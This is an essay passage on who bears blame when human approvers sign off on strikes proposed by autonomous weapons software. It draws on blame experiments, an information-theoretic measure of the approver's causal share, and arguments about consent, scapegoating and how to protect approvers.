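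In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) studied how people judge the commander. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on a thought experiment by Sparrow. General Smith sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

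Participants in each country held the human pilot more morally responsible than the AI. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. An effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI than when he had sent a human, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. Together, the general and the pilot received about as much responsibility whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

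People seem to assign a fairly fixed amount of blame for a given atrocity, and the commander gets more of it when there is no human pilot. Kneer and Christen say at one point that participants partly excused commanders who worked with an autonomous system, but in their own ratings, participants blamed the general more when an autonomous system replaced the pilot. They blamed him less only in comparison with a human pilot who had committed the crime himself.

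The experiment had no approver, so it didn't test whether adding one would shift blame from the general to the approver, though that may happen. Woods deliberately killed men who were surrendering, so he deserved nearly everything he got, whereas the operator in the truck example believed what her screen showed. Participants also rated the AI's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale overall. A government might be happy with that, because blaming software punishes nobody.

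In a 2015 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, the political scientist James Walsh found that respondents still held political and military leaders responsible for bad outcomes, along with the weapon's designers and programmers. This weakens the worry that nobody would be held accountable without a human approver. It also suggests that the public is willing to hold designers responsible if somebody draws attention to them.

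These studies all used short written stories that told participants exactly who did what. After a real strike, people learn who approved it long before they learn how the software was tested, if they ever do. A better experiment would have the approver say yes in every version of the story but vary what she could have known. A week later, it would tell participants the facts about the designers and see whether anyone changed their mind.

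### Measuring an approver's contribution

Judging whether someone took more blame than her control warranted requires some idea of how much control she had. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate this by measuring how much of the variation in a system's actions comes from the human rather than the machine. They call this causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on what happens, and distinguish it from legal or moral responsibility.

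Their measure uses entropy, a standard quantity from information theory for how uncertain an outcome is. If a strike happens with probability p, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when a strike is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let Z be what finally happens, strike or no strike, and let Y be everything the automation measured, inferred and recommended. The human's share is then

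Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine did, divided by the uncertainty when you don't know. It is 0 if knowing the machine's output removes all the uncertainty and 1 if it removes none.

Suppose a program examines vehicles on a road and recommends a strike on half of them, and the operator always follows its recommendation. Anyone who knows the recommendation then knows the outcome, so the numerator of the fraction is 0. Her share is therefore 0, even though her name is on every approval.

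Now suppose she departs from the recommendation 5 per cent of the time, at random and in both directions, sometimes refusing a recommended strike and sometimes striking a vehicle the program had passed over. Strikes still happen half the time, so the bottom of the fraction is still 1. The top is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286.

Her share is about 0.29, which is surprisingly large for one departure in twenty. Her departures were random, so she contributed nothing useful. If she ignored the program and tossed a coin for every vehicle, her share would be 1.

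An approver in the sense used here can only refuse strikes, so her score would be lower. If she refuses 5 per cent of the recommended strikes, the same formula gives about 0.14. The score is the same whether she picks the refusals at random or refuses exactly the 5 per cent that would have killed civilians, provided that nothing in the program's data distinguishes those strikes from the rest. The score measures only how much she changes the outcome. To tell whether she improves it, one needs her catch rate and the share of lawful strikes she refuses.

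Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simulated weapon that must tell targets from objects that look like them. The human and the machine get evidence about each object from different sources, and the human combines the two as well as possible. The human's share of responsibility depends mainly on which of them is better at telling targets from other objects. When the machine's ability is more than double the human's, the human's share drops below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the machine is less than a third as good as the human, the human is almost wholly responsible.

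The operator's share can rise again if her threshold for striking differs from the machine's. In one of their examples, the machine is three times as good as the operator, and her share is under 10 per cent when mistakes are weighted the same way for both. Her share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if her threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. It might be higher because she cares much more about avoiding civilian deaths than the machine's designers did. She then has reason to overrule the machine, even though it is better informed than she is, because its threshold is too low.

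In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator approves strikes or supervises with a stop button, because she has the same information and the same final say either way. This holds only because the model leaves out time, so the operator is never too distracted to respond.

These are best-case numbers, because the operator in the model is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, never gets tired and works in unchanging conditions. Real people may defer to the machine too much or too little. The shares are also averages over many decisions, so they can't show that an operator was 14 per cent responsible for a particular farmer's death. If she saw his children get into the truck and approved the strike, her low average share would not excuse her.

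Douer and Meyer warn that telling people they are responsible for outcomes they barely influenced may expose them to unjustified legal liability and lead them to blame themselves. Their measure could help identify such cases, but a low score can't excuse an approver by itself, because an operator who accepted every recommendation scores 0 whether she had no second camera or had one and never looked at it.

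An army could distinguish a scapegoated approver from one at fault by comparing her performance with the best possible performance from the same seat. It could estimate hers from its logs and the best possible from exercises in which it knows the right answers. If even an ideal operator with the same screen and the same minute to decide would have scored close to zero, the approver could have added almost nothing, and a board that reprimands her is punishing her for where she was posted. If an ideal operator would have scored 0.4 and caught half the wrongful strikes, the board has reason to question her decisions.

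## Whether it is fair to ask approvers to carry this risk

Armed forces may seldom scapegoat the people who approve strikes, but an approval rule still exposes someone to that risk. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) says a person can be fairly blamed only if she knows the situation, is able to intervene, and acts freely. The operator who approved the strike on the farmer's truck met the last two conditions, but with one minute and a grainy picture she did not know the situation. If her army reprimands her and never examines the software, she suffers because of a rule that exists to protect other people.

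A government could defend this by saying that soldiers already accept worse dangers, that approvers consent, or that civilians' lives matter more.

### Danger, consent and civilian lives

Armies order soldiers to cross minefields, so asking a lieutenant to risk their career by approving lethal force can seem minor by comparison. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about responsibility in institutions, notes that enlisting limits some ordinary rights, such as freedom of movement, and creates a duty to risk one's life.

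But the enemy laid the minefield, whereas undeserved blame comes from the approver's own side, which could avoid much of it by investigating properly. A closer comparison is a ministry that sends soldiers out in poor body armour to save money. The soldiers' willingness to face gunfire doesn't excuse the ministry. A wounded soldier can also expect treatment and respect, while a scapegoat gets a reputation for killing a family through carelessness. The comparison with combat does justify asking approvers to accept the smaller risk that even an honest inquiry will sometimes blame the wrong person, just as an army asks everyone to accept the risk of training accidents.

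The argument from consent fails for conscripts. It is weak even for volunteers, because someone who enlisted five years ago did not agree to answer for a program that didn't exist yet. To give meaningful consent, an approver would need to know the program's error rate and the pace of the work, and be able to turn down the post without harming her career. Even then, she could agree to explain every strike, or to resign if one killed civilians, but agreeing that people may call her careless would not make her careless. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, but she hasn't defaulted herself.

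The civilians' claim is much stronger. The farmer's sons had no part in the war and lost their lives, whereas the operator risks a reprimand, a discharge or at worst prison. Suppose 40 approvers stop 20 wrongful strikes in a campaign, and the army later punishes two of the approvers unfairly. Hardly anyone would let 20 families die to spare two officers. Many people would accept the two unfair punishments even if the approvers had stopped only one strike.

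However, the approvers' refusals would save the families even if no approver were unfairly punished. The army could stop the same 20 strikes and then hold inquiries that blame the right people. So the civilians' claim justifies appointing approvers, but it doesn't justify leaving them unprotected unless protecting them would lead to more deaths. The claim also assumes that approval saves lives on balance, which may be false if commanders use worse software because an approver is there.

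### The moral gambit

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed the idea of consent further in 2022. To close the responsibility gap, they want the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon to accept responsibility beforehand, including for outcomes they can't foresee. They call this a "moral gambit". If nobody will accept responsibility, the military would not be allowed to use the weapon. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) sets out this proposal and criticises it.

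Taddeo and Blanchard add safeguards to make the gambit fair. The people taking it must understand the weapon, be able to judge how predictable it is, weigh its risks against its benefits, and show that using it is necessary. The institution needs a way to find mistakes and compensate for them, and auditors who check how it acquires and uses the weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard limit the gambit to non-lethal weapons, so they do not use it to justify a drone strike.

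Even as a model, accepting responsibility for the software's errors suits a commander better than an approver. The commander who switches on the drone at dusk has chosen the weapon, the road and the hours, and could have left the drone on the ground, while the operator answering a prompt chose none of these. If her army makes her accept that responsibility, she takes the blame when a risk her superiors chose to run goes wrong.

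Chomanski doubts that the gambit would work even for senior officers. He imagines one called Jay, whose weapon unexpectedly does serious damage. For Jay's responsibility to mean much, he should face some legal, professional or reputational consequence. Chomanski expects him to face none, and cites the Kabul strike, for which no one was punished. He also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which called American military justice "commander-driven" because commanders decide which cases go to trial, even though an investigation might expose their own mistakes. Outsiders apply little pressure, since voters and legislators know little about foreign policy and, in 2010, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full time. An officer who expects no consequences loses nothing by accepting responsibility, and may use the weapon too readily.

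This criticism mostly concerns the United States. The inquiries in the previous section give it some support, though Israel's quick dismissal of two officers after the World Central Kitchen strikes is a counterexample.

He also considers what would happen if the safeguards worked. Officials might become too cautious, because people blame them for the harm they cause and seldom for the harm they fail to prevent. In the early 1980s, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. United Nations peacekeepers may have a similar problem. After the Srebrenica massacre, most missions gained authority to use lethal force to protect civilians,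 but they have hardly used it. Two lawyers whom Chomanski quotes say peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

Fear of blame could make an approver refuse every doubtful strike, since the army records her approvals and may never learn whether a refusal was wrong. That would often be good for civilians, but it could be very bad for a platoon waiting for air support. Her commander can push her the other way by demanding an explanation for each refusal, so she may end up afraid both to approve and to refuse.

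### Dividing the responsibility

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that soldiers have always shared responsibility for killing with their commanders, and that autonomous weapons don't change this. A soldier must judge only whether the target in front of him is lawful and whether the harm is proportionate, as far as he can see. His commander must also judge whether the attack serves the war's aims and whether the people and weapons he is sending are fit for it. Schieman's example is the fire-bombing of Japanese cities under General Curtis LeMay. Robert McNamara, who helped plan it, later said that he and LeMay had behaved as war criminals, but Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the men who dropped the bombs.

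Schieman also discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his unit kept him on duty. Schieman thinks that Green's leaders would have been negligent even if Green had never killed anyone, and that their negligence does not lessen his guilt.

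In the same way, a commander who fields a program he knows mislabels trucks is at fault whether or not an approver catches the mistake, and the approver's carelessness doesn't reduce his fault. The participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment seemed to divide a roughly fixed amount of blame between the general and the pilot. If Schieman is right, they should have judged each separately. A commander benefits from having an approver to blame only if people subtract her fault from his.

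Schieman considers the objection that it's unfair to blame commanders for what a machine unexpectedly does, and replies, "so much the worse for fairness". He argues that commanders are uniquely able to create the conditions for lawful killing. That may justify holding commanders to a harsh standard, but it doesn't justify holding approvers to the same one, because they create very few of those conditions.

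Miller explains more precisely how people can share responsibility for one strike. A soldier reports a man digging, perhaps to plant a bomb. A drone films the man, an analyst concludes that he is planting one, a commander orders the strike and an operator fires. Each person does a separate job, but they depend on one another and share the aim of killing the man only if he is planting a bomb. Miller holds each of them responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. Designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon was unpredictable also share responsibility for the harm it does.

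Joint responsibility need not be shared equally. Miller says an operator under orders may bear less of it but still shouldn't fire if the strike is unlawful. He thinks commanders should usually face heavier punishment than their subordinates, and he would allow courts to punish the unit itself.

When thirty people share responsibility, each may expect someone else to answer for the outcome. Miller would address this by assigning duties and penalties to each role beforehand. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, sketches such a division. In the truck case, that division would make the engineers answer for a screen that showed "enemy vehicle" without any sign of doubt, the commander for the one-minute limit, and the operator for how she used the minute.

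Sometimes there should be no approver. Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override, and he prefers human approval wherever it is militarily workable. Where it isn't, he would accept supervised weapons under certain conditions. The clearest case is when the supervisor has enough time and information to judge each target before the weapon fires. If many enemy aircraft attack where there are no civilians, she can't judge each one, but she can judge whether the attack is real and stop the whole response if it isn't.

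Miller's hardest case is a single attacker that arrives too fast for anyone to make an informed decision. Shooting it down would probably harm some civilians nearby, and letting it through would kill many more. Miller calls this a dilemma and thinks the right answer may vary with the setting. He holds the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon responsible for the outcome. Requiring an approver here would give investigators someone to blame, even though that person would have had no time to make an informed judgement.

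In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders could do their thinking before they deploy a very fast weapon. They would watch it work in slowed-down simulations, decide what it may do, and sign an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients write in case they later become unable to make medical decisions. This would put responsibility on people who had time to deliberate, but it would not help with facts that nobody can know in advance, such as whether a particular soldier will surrender.

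### What approvers may feel afterwards

An approver may blame herself even if nobody else does. Psychologists use the term *moral injury* for the lasting harm of doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder, but guilt and shame are more central to it than fear.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons, such as Riesen, expect them to spare operators this harm. The nearest evidence comes from crews who fly armed drones. A former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada said the fighting was 18 inches away, not 8,000 miles. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) cites a study by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. It also cites a paper by Saini and colleagues, which says that studies have consistently found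 more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews.

These studies measured conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, not moral injury. They suggest that distance doesn't reliably protect people from these conditions, but we can't infer from them how often approving strikes causes moral injury. Drone crews may also watch one man for days, which an approver with a minute per target never does.

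Longo describes why remote operators might find their work distressing. They see people in close-up but can't help them. Being in danger usually gives people a sense that they are permitted to kill, and operators may lack it because they face no danger themselves. Some feel remorse even when they broke no rule.

Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks people could also feel responsible for what a machine does by itself. He calls this *moral enmeshment*. American bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned some that were destroyed and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. Alexander also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell the driver he wasn't to blame, but think something was wrong with him if he felt nothing.

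Alexander presents this as theoretical, and he has no data from people who used autonomous weapons. Grieving for a robot is also different from feeling guilty about what it did. Still, if he is right, removing the approver may just move the distress to whoever launched the weapon. A nominal approver resembles Williams's driver, except that she also approved the use of force. If her army then wrongly declares her at fault, it confirms her worst belief about herself.

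### How scapegoating weakens the safeguard

Scapegoating can also reduce the benefits that were meant to justify the risk, because commanders and designers have less reason to fix the system if approvers take the blame.

In the earlier campaign, software proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrongful, and approvers catch 40 per cent of those. Suppose engineers could remove 30 of the 50 errors, but only by withdrawing the software for a month. Commanders would order the repair if they expected to answer for wrongful strikes, but not otherwise.

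| Arrangement | Wrongful proposals | Stopped by approvers | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver, nobody answers | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| No approver, commanders answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Approvers take the blame | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Approvers present, commanders take most of the blame | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Civilians suffer 30 wrongful strikes when approvers take all the blame, compared with 20 when there are no approvers and commanders are held accountable. Civilians would be worse off still if nobody were held accountable.

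Sharing the blame equally might not be enough, because even approvers who do their job well make the repair seem less urgent to the commander. Suppose he thinks that losing the program for a month would be as bad as taking full blame for ten wrongful strikes. Without approvers, the repair prevents 30 wrongful strikes, so he orders it if he expects more than a third of the blame (10/30). Approvers would stop 12 of those strikes anyway, so with them the repair prevents only 18, and he orders it only if he expects more than 56 per cent of the blame (10/18).

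No one has directly measured this effect in an army. The car-crash experiments by Awad, Levine and their colleagues suggest that a human monitor can shield a machine's makers from blame. Armies have other reasons to fix bad software, since it wastes missiles and lets real enemies escape. If commanders are rarely held accountable for wrongful strikes anyway, as Chomanski argues, approvers have little blame to take from them.

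Schieman expects blame to help, because operators and commanders who are directly responsible have a strong incentive not to overestimate these machines. That is plausible for a commander, who can withdraw a program or restrict where it operates. An approver can only refuse the program's proposals and report its mistakes, and if she expects her reports to be used as evidence against her, the engineers may never hear about those mistakes.

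### Control and blame together

Whether approval is worth the risk therefore depends on how much control the approver has and on who takes the blame.

| | Blame falls on the approver alone | Blame is shared up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Real control** | She can stop errors, delay a dangerous step and consider the person targeted. Only the last decision gets an explanation, and faults in the system persist. | All four benefits are possible, and commanders have reason to repair the system. |
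| **Nominal approval** | Investigators have a name, and little else survives. | Commanders answer and may repair the system, but they could do both without her. |

An approver who has real control but takes all the blame may deserve some of it. But this arrangement may not last. Colleagues who see her punished will start refusing anything doubtful, and their commanders may respond by pressing them to approve or replacing them with supervisors.

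Nominal approval with shared blame is kinder to approvers but does little for the people targeted. It may be useful mainly as a temporary arrangement, because if investigators kept finding that approvers had no chance of catching errors, the army would have good reason to give them more time or remove them.

Human approval doesn't guarantee every benefit, even when the approver has real control and blame is shared. A lieutenant who is excellent at recognizing when a truck belongs to a farmer may have no say over escalation and no permission to show mercy.

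None of the three defences works where approval is nominal and the approver takes all the blame. She is at risk because her own army chose not to protect her, she probably wasn't told enough to consent, and she protects very few civilians.

### What protecting approvers would cost

Of the protections for approvers, enough time to decide requires the most staff. At 72 seconds each, 1,000 proposals take 20 hours to review, which three officers can manage in an eight-hour shift. At 12 minutes each, they take 200 hours and need 25 officers. The longer review won't lose fixed targets, but a moving truck may be gone by the time it ends. An army that can't find 25 officers could propose fewer strikes. Giving approvers the authority to refuse requires no extra staff, but commanders must accept that they will lose some lawful targets.

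Refusing must also carry no penalty. A frightened approver might then refuse everything, so commanders would need to check her judgement with planted test cases. If it was poor, they would move her to other work without a mark on her record. A written promise not to punish refusals may not be enough to protect approvers. When Private Justin Watt reported Green's crimes, his battalion commander reportedly said that Watt was lucky not to face charges for making false statements. Approvers therefore need somebody outside their chain of command they can complain to, which means a few more staff.

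Preserving records need not slow a strike if the system automatically saves what the approver saw, how long she had and how many proposals she had already handled. But typing a reason for each of 400 proposals, at 30 seconds each, would take three hours and 20 minutes of her shift. Longo recommends recording the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, which would help an approver who made a sensible decision that ended badly. He also warns that data collected to detect tired operators could later be used to discipline them, so an army should restrict who can use such records.

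An inquiry into design and command needs investigators who understand software and do not report to the commander under investigation. It may also require suspending the program, which could delay many lawful strikes. Longo would distinguish culpable violations from failures of competence or overload and from reasonable disagreements about the rules. Only culpable violations warrant punishment, and someone who was overloaded needs a lighter workload.

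Compensation by the state doesn't delay any strike and needs few extra staff. The farmer's widow would get help without proving that the operator did anything wrong, and the state could also pay for the operator's lawyer and medical care. If the money came from the treasury, though, commanders might treat wrongful strikes as somebody else's expense. Charging part of the compensation to the command that ran the program would give its commanders a reason to fix the program.
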